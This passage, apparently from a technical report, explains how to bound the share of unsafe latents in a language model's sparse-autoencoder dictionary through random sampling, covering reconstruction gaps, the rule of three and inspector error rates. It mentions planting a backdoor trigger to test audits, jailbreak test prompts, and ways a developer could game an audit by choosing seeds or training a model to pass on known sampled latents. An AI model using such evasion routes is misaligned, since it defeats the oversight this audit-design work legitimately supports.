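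Readable latents are not evidence that a dictionary has captured the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a real model while keeping every latent's direction close to its random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones.

### What the reconstruction misses

A dictionary's error is the difference between the model's activations and the dictionary's reconstruction of them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that this error is partly predictable from the activations, so an auditor can't ignore it as random noise. They studied public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A linear formula based on the activations accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the size of the error, and 15 to 72 percent of the variation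 in the error itself, including its direction. The dictionaries seem to mostly fail to learn whole regions of the activation space.

Larger dictionaries had smaller errors but tended to do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error that the formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, at least in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues think the predictable part contains features that a larger dictionary could still learn, and that the rest may be something dictionaries of this kind can't represent. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

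When Templeton and colleagues changed a latent's value, they added the dictionary's reconstruction error back unchanged so that the rest of the model would work normally. An effect test done this way can't reveal what the unreconstructed part of the activity does, because it never changes that part.

Smith and colleagues' comparison of classifiers for harmful intent suggests a similar gap for a concept that matters for safety. The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets and on held-out jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). The linear probe scored 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so the activations clearly contained information about harmful intent.

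Smith and colleagues suspected that the classifiers built on latents did worse because the dictionary had missed features specific to chat, since its training text contained none of the model's own replies. Further training on conversations helped but closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction. The probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost some information about harmful intent but kept most of it.

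One possible explanation is that the dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions or learned them poorly. Harmful intent may also be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. Or the classifiers may have relied on latents for accidental differences between the datasets. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are true at once. An auditor can't tell which apply by reading latents, and may find no latent for harmful intent in a model whose activations clearly represent it.

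### Why a larger sample does not help

A feature with no latent has no chance of entering the sample, whether the auditor draws 3,000 latents or all 12 million. Suppose two models have identical dictionaries, but the second model also has 10,000 unsafe features that its dictionary lacks, while the first has no features missing from its dictionary. Any given sample is as likely in one audit as in the other, so the auditor can't use the sample to tell the two models apart. Similarly, a telephone poll can't reach people without phones by calling more numbers.

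The auditor therefore can't extend the bound to the whole model. Suppose the dictionary lacks another 12 million features. The invented audit allows for up to 12,000 unsafe latents on the list, but it doesn't cover the missing features. If all of those were unsafe, about 50 percent of the 24 million total would be unsafe. Only evidence from outside the sample can rule out this absurdly pessimistic case.

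Comparing two dictionaries gives an unreliable estimate of the total number of features. The method is borrowed from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If 30 percent of one dictionary's latents reappear in another of the same size, the estimated total is about 3.3 times the number of features in either dictionary. This calculation assumes that all features are equally easy to find. Rare features are hard for both dictionaries to learn, which makes the estimate too low. The dictionaries also divide some regions differently, which makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

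### Dictionaries for rare concepts

One way to fill gaps is to train a dictionary on text where the rare concept is common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2025) used about 9,000 tokens of physics writing to search a large collection of web text for similar passages. They then continued training an existing dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The resulting dictionary's latents covered more of the rare physics words than those of a dictionary given the same extra training on general text. The approach gave similar results for toxic language. Preparing the search cost about $5, compared with roughly $200 for training a new dictionary.

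Muhamed and colleagues also changed what training tries to minimise. Normal training reduces the average error, so a few badly reconstructed rare examples hardly matter. Their alternative, for $N$ examples with errors $L_1$ to $L_N$, is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

A larger $t$ gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors. If two examples have errors of 1 and 3, their ordinary average is 2. The formula gives about 2.7 when $t=2$ and approaches 3 as $t$ grows. Muhamed and colleagues report that this weighting improves the detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduces precise control over them.

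In a practical test, researchers used a specialised dictionary to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 12.5 percent higher than with a general dictionary.

A specialised dictionary gives the auditor an additional list of features, which needs its own sample and its own bound. It works well for dangers the auditor can already describe, such as help with biological weapons, but is much less useful for dangers nobody has thought of, because the search needs examples to start from.

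### Checks to publish with the bound

The auditor can't measure everything the list lacks, but a few checks would show how far to trust it. The first is to train a second dictionary with a different seed and publish the share of latents that reappear. The auditor should also inspect a fresh sample of 3,000 latents from the second dictionary, which takes another 250 hours. If one sample has no unsafe latents and the other has several, the clean result depended on the seed. If neither has any, the auditor has one bound for each list, though a rare feature could still be missing from both lists.

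The auditor should also publish the reconstruction error separately for each kind of text, because the error on conversations or jailbreaks could be much larger than the average over web pages. It also helps to report how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. A large error is a sign that the list is incomplete, though features can be missing even when the error is small.

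The most direct check is to search the list for rare concepts that the model is known to have. The auditor could choose 100 concepts at each of several frequencies, such as one mention in 10 million tokens and one in 100 million, confirm that the model knows them, and then search for their latents as Templeton and colleagues did for the London boroughs. If only 60 of the 100 concepts at one frequency had a latent, the list would have large gaps at that frequency. Readers still couldn't use the 60 percent to correct the bound, because unsafe features may be harder to find than concepts like boroughs.

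With enough access, the auditor could make this test more realistic by training a copy of the model to misbehave when it receives an invented trigger phrase. The auditor would then train a dictionary on the copy, using text that doesn't contain the phrase, and check whether any latent responds to the phrase. If none does, the same method could miss a real backdoor in the original model. Finding such a latent would be encouraging, though a planted backdoor may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

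## Drawing an equal-chance sample and reading a result of zero

The auditor can draw the sample once the list and the criterion are settled. Every latent on the list must have the same chance of selection, and the inspectors must judge every latent drawn.

### Making the draw

The simplest method is to number the latents from 1 to 12 million and have a computer pick 3,000 different numbers at random. The computer generates its random numbers from a seed, so anyone with the list, the program and the seed can repeat the draw and check that the auditor inspected the right latents.

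The developer should not choose the seed. Suppose 12,000 latents are unsafe and the developer already knows which ones. About one seed in 20 gives a sample that misses them all, so a developer who tried 100 seeds would almost certainly find one. To prevent this, the auditor can publish the list first and then take the seed from something nobody controls, such as the following week's lottery numbers.

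### The bound for a clean sample

If a share $p$ of the latents is unsafe, a random draw picks a safe one with probability $1-p$. The chance that $n$ draws all pick safe latents is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 draws, this chance is about 74 percent if the prevalence is 0.01 percent, 5 percent if it is 0.1 percent, and 3 in 10 million if it is 0.5 percent. A clean sample would be unremarkable in the first case and almost impossible in the last. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the prevalence at which a clean sample has a 5 percent chance:

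$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend the rule for samples of more than 30.

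For 3,000 clean latents, the rule gives 0.1 percent, or 12,000 of the 12 million. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.0998 percent, or 11,977. Both figures depend on the inspectors recognising every unsafe latent they see.

The rule of three is less accurate for a small subgroup. Suppose the auditor decided in advance to report separately on biology, and 20 of the sampled latents concern it. The rule gives a bound of 15 percent, while the exact bound is 13.9 percent. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposes $3/(n+1.7)$, which gives 13.8 percent.

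The 95 percent confidence level describes how often the procedure works. If auditors repeated the draw many times, at most 5 percent of their bounds would fall below the true prevalence. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that this dictionary has fewer than 12,000 unsafe latents. To conclude that, the auditor would also need to estimate how likely different prevalences were before the draw.

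An auditor can reduce the chance of error by using a higher confidence level. At 99 percent, the bound for a clean sample is about $4.6/n$, or up to 18,400 unsafe latents. At 99.9 percent, it is about $6.9/n$, or up to 27,600. Some software reports a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error in each direction and raises the upper bound to about $3.7/n$. The auditor should say which kind of bound the audit uses, because at 95 percent confidence the same clean sample gives a one-sided bound of 0.10 percent and a two-sided bound of 0.12 percent.

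### When the sample contains unsafe latents

If the inspectors find $k$ unsafe latents, the auditor looks for the prevalence at which a sample would contain $k$ or fewer only 5 percent of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $j$ unsafe latents in $n$ draws. With $k=0$ only the first term remains, and the equation is the one for a clean sample. For larger counts a spreadsheet can solve it. The results for 3,000 inspected latents are:

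| Unsafe latents found | Approximate formula | Upper bound | Unsafe latents the bound allows | Best single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 12,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | 19,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% | 31,000 | 12,000 |

The best single estimate of the share of unsafe latents in the list is the share in the sample. Finding one unsafe latent in the sample instead of none raises the bound by a little more than half. It also proves that the list contains an unsafe latent and gives researchers one to study, which may matter more than the change in the bound.

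Many introductory courses teach a different formula, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed share, but it fails badly here. If the sample contains no unsafe features, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero, which would be justified only if the auditor had read the whole list. If the sample contains one unsafe feature, the formula gives about $2.6/n$, which is lower than the correct bound for a sample with none. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper for emergency physicians, recommends the exact binomial calculation whenever a study records few or no adverse events.

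### Sampling from a finite list

The binomial formula treats every draw as if it came from the full list. An audit doesn't put latents back after drawing them, so the list shrinks slightly with each draw. If $K$ of the $N$ latents are unsafe, the chance that a sample of $n$ misses them all is

$$\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = \frac{N-n}{N}\cdot\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-n-K+1}{N-K+1}$$

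The right-hand side multiplies the chances that each unsafe latent, taken one at a time, is left out of the sample. This is the hypergeometric version of the calculation. The upper bound is the largest $K$ for which the product is at least 5 percent.

For 3,000 draws from 12 million, the hypergeometric formula gives a bound of 11,975 unsafe latents, and the binomial formula gives 11,977. The difference matters only when the sample is a large part of the list. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had 4,096 latents. If an auditor inspected 3,000 of them and found none unsafe, the binomial bound would be four unsafe latents, but the hypergeometric bound would be only two. If the auditor inspected all 4,096 and still found none, the hypergeometric bound would correctly be zero.

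### Related latents do not spoil the bound

Latents often come in families. Templeton and colleagues looked at the latents closest in direction to one for immunology and found separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines. Safety-related latents may also form groups. *SAFER* (2025) studied dictionaries for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Safety-related latents formed clear clusters on a two-dimensional map of the latents' directions. Those for refusing harmful requests were apart from those for cybercrime and disrespectful language.

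Overlapping meanings don't make an equal-chance sample of 3,000 latents less informative about how many are unsafe, because the randomness comes from the draw. Each latent is already safe or unsafe under the criterion, and every possible set of 3,000 is equally likely. The chance of missing all the unsafe latents depends on how many there are, the length of the list and the size of the sample. If 12,000 latents are unsafe, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5 percent chance of missing them all, whether they are scattered across the dictionary or clustered together. Overlap would be a problem if the auditor had taken whatever latents were at hand and assumed they behaved like independent observations.

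The bound would fail if the auditor drew whole families instead of individual latents. An auditor could also get 3,000 latents by picking 30 at random and reading the 99 nearest neighbours of each, because similar latents are quicker to judge together. But if unsafe latents come in families of 100, the auditor has in effect made only 30 draws, and the bound rises to about 9.5 percent, or 1.1 million latents. Reading a block of consecutively numbered latents could cause the same problem if similar latents have nearby numbers.

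### Stopping early, replacing latents and changing the criterion

An auditor can stop early while the sample is still clean, as long as the bound uses the number of latents the inspectors judged. After 1,500 clean latents, for example, the bound is 0.2 percent. The bound is lowest if the auditor stops just before the first unsafe latent. Even then, it falls below the true unsafe rate $p$ only about 5 percent of the time, because a clean run has about a 5 percent chance of lasting longer than $3/p$ latents. The website Decision Science News simulated a tester who stops halfway to the first defect, and almost all the upper bounds were above the true rate.

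The bound becomes unreliable if the auditor finds an unsafe latent and keeps sampling until the result looks acceptable. Suppose a developer needs a bound of 0.1 percent. The first 3,000 latents include an unsafe one, so the auditor extends the sample to 4,744, where one find would give the required bound. If the auditor then finds a second unsafe latent, the sample grows to 6,296. When the true prevalence is just above 0.1 percent, this plan gives a passing result about 9 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. Each further extension raises that chance. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, or write down the planned extensions and calculate a bound that allows for them.

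Replacing latents that are hard to judge can distort the result more. Suppose the output is too garbled to judge for 300 of the 3,000 latents, and an inspector replaces them with 300 that are easier to judge. The clean result then covers only the latents that inspectors can judge, about 10.8 million of the 12 million. The other 1.2 million could all be unsafe without affecting it. If the auditor instead keeps the 300 and counts them as unsafe, as the invented audit's rules require, the bound is about 11 percent. This bound is much higher, but it accounts for the latents that the inspectors could not judge.

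Exclusions can be very large. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measured how reliably latents fire on new text that fits their description. It included only latents that had at least 15 examples of firing in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90 percent of those examples after they were shortened. In Google's public dictionaries for its Gemma models, these conditions excluded 51 percent of latents at a dictionary size of 65,000 and 79 percent at a size of one million. The filter made sense for that experiment, though the paper acknowledges that it may favour simpler latents. In an audit of 12 million latents, excluding 79 percent would leave about 9.5 million outside the bound.

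Changing the criterion after seeing the sample also makes a clean result too easy to get. Suppose an auditor tries five criteria, each with a true prevalence just above 0.1 percent, and latents that meet one are no more likely to meet another. Each criterion has a 5 percent chance of giving a clean sample, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

An auditor with good reason to use all five can name them in advance, report every result and calculate each bound at 99 percent confidence. The chance that any of the five bounds is too low is then at most 5 percent.

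### What a clean sample cannot exclude

If the list contains 100 unsafe latents, each has a one in 4,000 chance of entering the sample. The chance that 3,000 draws catch at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4000}\right)^{100} \approx 2.5\%$$

An auditor would therefore get a clean sample 97.5 percent of the time from this dictionary and 100 percent of the time from one with no unsafe latents, so a clean sample barely helps the auditor distinguish between them.

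To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of $K$ unsafe latents, the auditor needs a sample of about $N(1-0.05^{1/K})$. For the list of 12 million, this gives:

| Unsafe latents on the list | Chance that 3,000 draws catch at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92% | 3,600 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 36,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 354,000 | 29,500 |
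| 10 | 0.25% | 3.1 million | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.025% | 11.4 million | 950,000 |

Looking for a tenth as many unsafe latents takes almost ten times as much work, until the sample takes up a large part of the list. A team of 15 inspectors working 2,000 hours a year could look for 100 unsafe latents in about a year, but would need almost nine years to look for ten.

### Adding prior beliefs

The rule of three does not use anything the auditor knew before drawing the sample. In a Bayesian analysis, the auditor expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible prevalences, and then updates the prior using the sample.

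Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a dictionary has no unsafe latents or 24,000 of them. If it has 24,000, a random sample of 3,000 latents would contain none of them only about one time in 400. A sample with no unsafe latents then lowers the probability of 24,000 from 50 percent to about 0.25 percent. If the auditor instead thinks none and 100 equally likely, the same result lowers the probability of 100 only from 50 percent to 49.4 percent.

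A more realistic prior covers every possible prevalence. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback use beta distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. For an auditor, a $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ prior is equivalent to having already inspected $a+b$ latents and found $a$ of them unsafe. After $n$ more latents with none unsafe, the auditor's belief becomes $\text{Beta}(a,\,b+n)$.

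Several priors could count as neutral for an auditor with no relevant knowledge, and they give different upper limits on prevalence. $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ treats every prevalence as equally likely. After 3,000 clean latents, it puts 95 percent of the probability below 0.1 percent, which nearly matches the limit from the rule of three. $\text{Beta}(0.5,0.5)$, another common choice, lowers the limit to 0.064 percent, or about 7,700 of the 12 million latents. As both parameters approach zero, so does the limit. With $\text{Beta}(0.01,0.01)$, it is about 13 latents.

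Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis can't be called objective when supposedly neutral priors give such different answers. They add that all these priors assign a 50 percent chance to a proportion above one half, which is usually absurd for a rare event. An auditor who expects very few unsafe latents would be unlikely to start with even odds that most of the dictionary is unsafe.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real evidence. In their main example, an old contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new agent's risk, 12 times the old agent's known risk. They instead use a prior with an average equal to the old agent's risk and a 95 percent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75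 percent. After the 167 patients, the average risk falls to 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.11 percent.

An audit could do the same if there were earlier audits of similar dictionaries. If they justified a prior equivalent to one unsafe latent in 2,000, or $\text{Beta}(1,1999)$, then after 3,000 more clean latents the mean estimate would be 0.02 percent, or 2,400 latents, with a 95 percent chance that the number is below about 7,200. Without such a record, the prior is mostly guesswork, and a developer's guess could easily favour its own model. The auditor should therefore publish the count, the sample size and the ordinary bound, so that readers can apply their own priors. A Bayesian estimate would also be useful if the auditor explains where the prior came from.

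Winkler and colleagues have a good argument against publishing only the upper bound, though, because a cautious figure can be misleading in a later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Treating that limit as the actual rate gave a probability of under 2 percent that she had the disorder, while a more realistic rate of 1 in 14,000 gave about 5 percent.

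### Kinds of latent not yet seen

Inspectors can also use the sample to estimate what share of the list consists of kinds of latent they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this share, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

Suppose a sample of ten latents has four about computer code, three about cities, and one each about chemistry, sarcasm and Hebrew. Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is that 3/10, or 30 percent, of the list belongs to kinds not in the sample. This is because if we set aside each latent in turn, its kind is missing from the other nine in three cases out of ten: chemistry, sarcasm and Hebrew. The next latent drawn should be of a new kind about as often.

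In the invented audit, suppose 600 kinds appear exactly once among the 3,000 sampled latents. Then an estimated 20 percent of the dictionary, or 2.4 million latents, belongs to kinds that no inspector has seen. The bound on unsafe latents still covers them, since they had the same chance of selection as the rest. But the auditor should not claim to know everything the dictionary contains.

The estimate is more useful when a sample contains unsafe latents. Suppose another audit finds six in 3,000. If all six are of different kinds, an estimated 0.2 percent of the list, or 24,000 latents, belongs to unsafe kinds the inspectors haven't seen, so fixing the six known kinds would probably leave most of the problem in place. If all six are of the same kind, the estimate for unseen unsafe kinds is zero, and fixing that one kind might remove most of the problem.

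The result depends on how finely the inspectors divide latents into kinds, since narrower kinds are more likely to appear only once. It is also an estimate, not an upper bound. If the sample contains no unsafe latents, the estimate for unseen unsafe kinds is zero, but like the zero count itself, this does not prove that none exist.

### Random samples in published research

No published audit seems to use a random sample to bound how many of a dictionary's latents are unsafe. Researchers have drawn random samples of latents, but mostly to see whether people can understand them.

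Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work and found that six of the first eight latents he examined seemed interpretable, though he noted that he had not studied this rigorously. If we treat the eight as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the interpretable share of the dictionary runs from about 35 to 97 percent, so the dictionary could be mostly uninterpretable or almost entirely interpretable.

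The interval also leaves out about 60 percent of Nanda's dictionary. He had set aside the latents that fired on less than one token in 10,000, which did not seem interpretable. If none of them were, the interpretable share of the whole dictionary would be between about 14 and 39 percent.

The same filter would ruin the invented audit by removing at least 11 million of its 12 million latents from the list. On average 100 latents fire per token, so the firing rates of all 12 million add up to 100. At most one million latents can fire on at least one token in 10,000, because one million times 1/10,000 is already 100.

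Bricken and colleagues did a larger test by hand. An annotator who didn't know which items were latents and which were neurons scored how well an explanation fitted each item at different strengths of firing. The scores covered 412 ranges of strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Several ranges can come from the same latent, so a confidence interval for the dictionary should be based on the number of latents, not the number of scores. The team had excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents, about 11 percent, because they were dead or extremely rare.

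Templeton and colleagues found their 100 random latents more interpretable, on average, than 100 random neurons. If inspectors had also checked those latents against a criterion for "unsafe" and found none, the upper bound on the unsafe share would have been about 3 percent, or about 354,000 of the 12 million latents on the list. The same result for the 50 latents that the team examined by hand would have given a bound of about 5.8 percent, or about 700,000 latents.

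Templeton and colleagues also drew a random subset of latents from their smallest dictionary and found that 82 percent of them had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The precision of that figure as an estimate for the whole dictionary depends on the size of the subset. With 100 latents, the 95 percent interval would be about 73 to 89 percent, and with 1,000 it would be about 79 to 84 percent.

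Some recent projects have classified latents by relevance to safety, but for other purposes. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) has a language model read a description of each candidate latent and decide whether it concerns safety. Under the instructions, violence and deception qualify, but so do refusals and moral judgment. *SAFER* scores latents from 1 to 5, and a latent can get the top score for either unsafe content or refusing it. A latent that helps the model refuse a request for a bomb recipe could therefore score as high as one that helps it write the recipe.

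The largest count is in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), which uses latents to choose training examples. It identified 54,390 safety-related latents for one dataset and 30,861 for another using LlamaScope, a public set of dictionaries. It then trained an adapted dictionary on an equal mixture of safety-related and general text. The count for the first dataset rose to 58,729, including 11,776 latents that were not in the original set. Most of the new latents concerned harmful topics such as money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes.

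These counts don't measure the prevalence of unsafe latents, because they classify latents by topic and leave out those that never fired on the text the project was choosing from. They do suggest that a broad topic criterion would rarely give a sample with zero matches.

### When the bound is useful

Finding no unsafe latents in a random sample is strong evidence against a claim that they are common. If 1 percent of a model's latents were unsafe, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them only about 5 percent of the time, and an inspector could check a sample of that size in 25 hours. Finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would rule out a 1 percent rate beyond reasonable doubt, for that list of latents and that criterion for "unsafe".

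The bound also helps developers plan a full review. If every unsafe latent needed eight hours of further investigation, 12,000 of them would take 96,000 hours, in addition to the million hours needed to read the list. Researchers can also use the bound to judge whether random reading is a good way to find examples. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent or less, finding ten unsafe latents to study would require reading at least 10,000 latents on average, which would take more than 800 hours. They would do better to search with targeted prompts, as Templeton and colleagues did.

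Comparing two models by their bounds can be misleading, because the bound depends on the size of the sample as well as the number of finds. Suppose auditors inspected 300 latents from an old model and found none unsafe, which gives a bound of 1 percent. They then inspected 3,000 from its replacement and found two unsafe, which gives a bound of 0.21 percent. The new model has the lower bound, even though it is the only one known to have unsafe latents.

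Comparing counts works better when the samples are the same size. If two dictionaries have the same prevalence and the auditor draws 3,000 latents from each, any unsafe latent found is equally likely to come from either. If the auditor finds three in total, the chance that all three come from the new model's dictionary is one in eight, so three to zero is weak evidence of a difference. With five, the chance is one in 32. The dictionaries should also be the same type and size.

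Adding the bounds from separate layers gives a total that is too high. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 latents from each of four layers, with 12 million latents per layer, and finds none unsafe. Each layer has a bound of 12,000 unsafe latents, and the four bounds add up to 48,000. But the chance of getting four clean samples depends on the total number of unsafe latents, and it falls to 5 percent when that total is about 12,000, so the correct bound for all four layers together is also about 12,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three partly because combining separate bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent.

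An auditor can also use the bound to check how much an update has changed a model. The auditor keeps the same dictionary and 3,000 latents, and repeats the effect tests after the update. If no latent has gone from safe to unsafe, the rule of three limits the share of the whole list that has done so to 0.1 percent. This works only if the dictionary still reconstructs the updated model's activations well and the developer doesn't know which latents are in the sample before finishing the update. A developer who knew could train the model to behave well on those 3,000 alone.

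## Allowing for inspectors who miss unsafe features

The upper bound of 12,000 assumes that inspectors recognise every unsafe latent in the sample, which is too optimistic. A harmful output can look ordinary, and the test prompts may not trigger the harm. An inspector who marked all 3,000 latents safe without looking would also report a clean sample. The auditor therefore needs to know how often inspectors catch an unsafe latent.

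### Dividing the bound by the sensitivity

Sensitivity, written $s$, is the share of unsafe latents that the inspection flags. If a share $p$ of the list is unsafe, a random draw produces an unsafe latent that inspectors flag with probability $ps$. Assume for now that they never flag a safe one. The chance of no flags in $n$ draws is $(1-ps)^n$, and setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

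This is the rule of three divided by the sensitivity. For the invented audit it gives:

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 3,000 latents with no flags | Latents needed for a bound of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 13,300 | 3,300 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 30,000 |

Sensitivity has to cover the whole procedure. In the invented audit, a computer runs 20 prompts and an inspector reads the outputs. If the prompts bring out the harm in 80 percent of unsafe latents, and inspectors notice it in 75 percent of those cases, the sensitivity is 60 percent. Even if inspectors noticed the harm every time the prompts brought it out, the sensitivity would be only 80 percent.

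An auditor with another 250 hours could have a second inspector reread the same outputs. If the two inspectors' mistakes were unrelated, together they would notice about 94 percent of the visible harm, which would raise sensitivity to 75 percent and lower the bound to 16,000. Testing 3,000 new latents instead would lower the bound to 10,000. That is the better use of the time because rereading helps only with unsafe latents that the first inspector missed.

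*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how veterinary researchers use the same calculation to show that a cattle disease is absent from a region, or at least rarer than a prevalence chosen in advance.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also flag safe latents. Specificity is the share of safe latents they pass. A specificity of 99 percent would produce about 30 false alarms in a sample of 3,000, even if the dictionary contained no unsafe latents. If the auditor counted all 30 as unsafe, the bound would rise to about 1.35 percent, or more than 160,000 latents.

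When unsafe latents are rare, most flags are false. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent and a sensitivity of 60 percent, the inspectors would flag about two unsafe latents in the sample along with the 30 safe ones, so only about 6 percent of the flags would be correct.

The usual remedy is to investigate every flag. Meletis and colleagues note that disease surveys normally treat specificity as perfect because, when an infection is rare, someone follows up each positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. An auditor could rerun each flagged latent on new prompts and have a second inspector judge the results. At two hours each, 30 flags would take 60 hours. The follow-up might wrongly dismiss some unsafe latents, so the measured sensitivity has to include that step.

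Another option is to accept some flags and allow for them in the calculation. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* does this for a tapeworm infection, using a test with 94 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity. A sample of 7,500 can contain up to 187 positive results and still show with 99 percent confidence that prevalence is below 1 percent. A sample of 500 can contain at most eight, and a region with no infection would meet that limit only 33 percent of the time.

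This approach would require a very large sample in the invented audit, which aims for a bound of 0.1 percent. With 60 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, the auditor would need to inspect about 80,000 latents to have even a 50 percent chance of passing a dictionary with nothing unsafe in it. Following up the 30 flags would take far less work.

A sample with no flags provides a check on specificity but not on sensitivity. If the final specificity were 99 percent, the chance of no flags among 3,000 safe latents would be about one in 12 trillion, so a count of zero means the specificity must be much higher.

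### Correcting a count above zero

If the auditor can't follow up the flags, a standard formula corrects the count. Let $f$ be the share of the sample that inspectors flag and $c$ the specificity. The flags come from unsafe latents that inspectors catch and safe ones that they flag by mistake:

$$f = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

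$$\hat{p} = \frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose inspectors with 60 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity flag 48 of 3,000 latents, or 1.6 percent. The estimated prevalence is $(0.016-0.01)/0.59$, which is about 1.0 percent, or 122,000 latents. If they flag only 20, the estimate is −0.6 percent. A negative estimate can arise by chance or because the assumed specificity is too low. If inspectors flag safe and unsafe latents at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about prevalence.

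The correction can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from a reference group of only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

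Rogan and Gladen also proposed a confidence interval based on a normal approximation, but it performs poorly according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) avoid the approximation in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test*. They start with 99.9 percent intervals for the positive rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. For each possible prevalence, they simulate surveys using many combinations of values from those intervals, and keep the prevalence if any combination could plausibly have produced the observed data. The three starting intervals use 0.3 percentage points of the allowed 5 percent error, which leaves 4.7 points for the simulations.

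Cai and colleagues' main example is similar in size to the invented audit. In April 2020, 50 of 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara county, California, tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. In the first validation data, the test had given a false positive for three of 371 reference samples. At that rate, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false, but with so few reference samples, the true false-positive rate could have been high enough to account for all 50. All but one of the methods compared in the paper gave an interval for prevalence that included zero.

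### Measuring sensitivity with known unsafe latents

To measure sensitivity, the auditor can mix latents already known to be unsafe into the sample. They must meet the written criterion for "unsafe", and someone other than the inspectors should choose them. The inspectors see them in random order, in the same format as the rest, without knowing how many there are. Afterwards the auditor removes them from the main count and calculates the share the inspectors caught.

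Suppose the auditor adds 100 known latents and the inspectors flag 70. Using 70 percent as the sensitivity would give a bound of about 17,000, but the inspectors may have been lucky. The auditor should use a lower bound on $s$ instead, and share the allowed 5 percent error between the two estimates:

1. Allow a 2.5 percent chance of error for the sensitivity. With 70 of 100 caught, the exact binomial lower bound is 60 percent.
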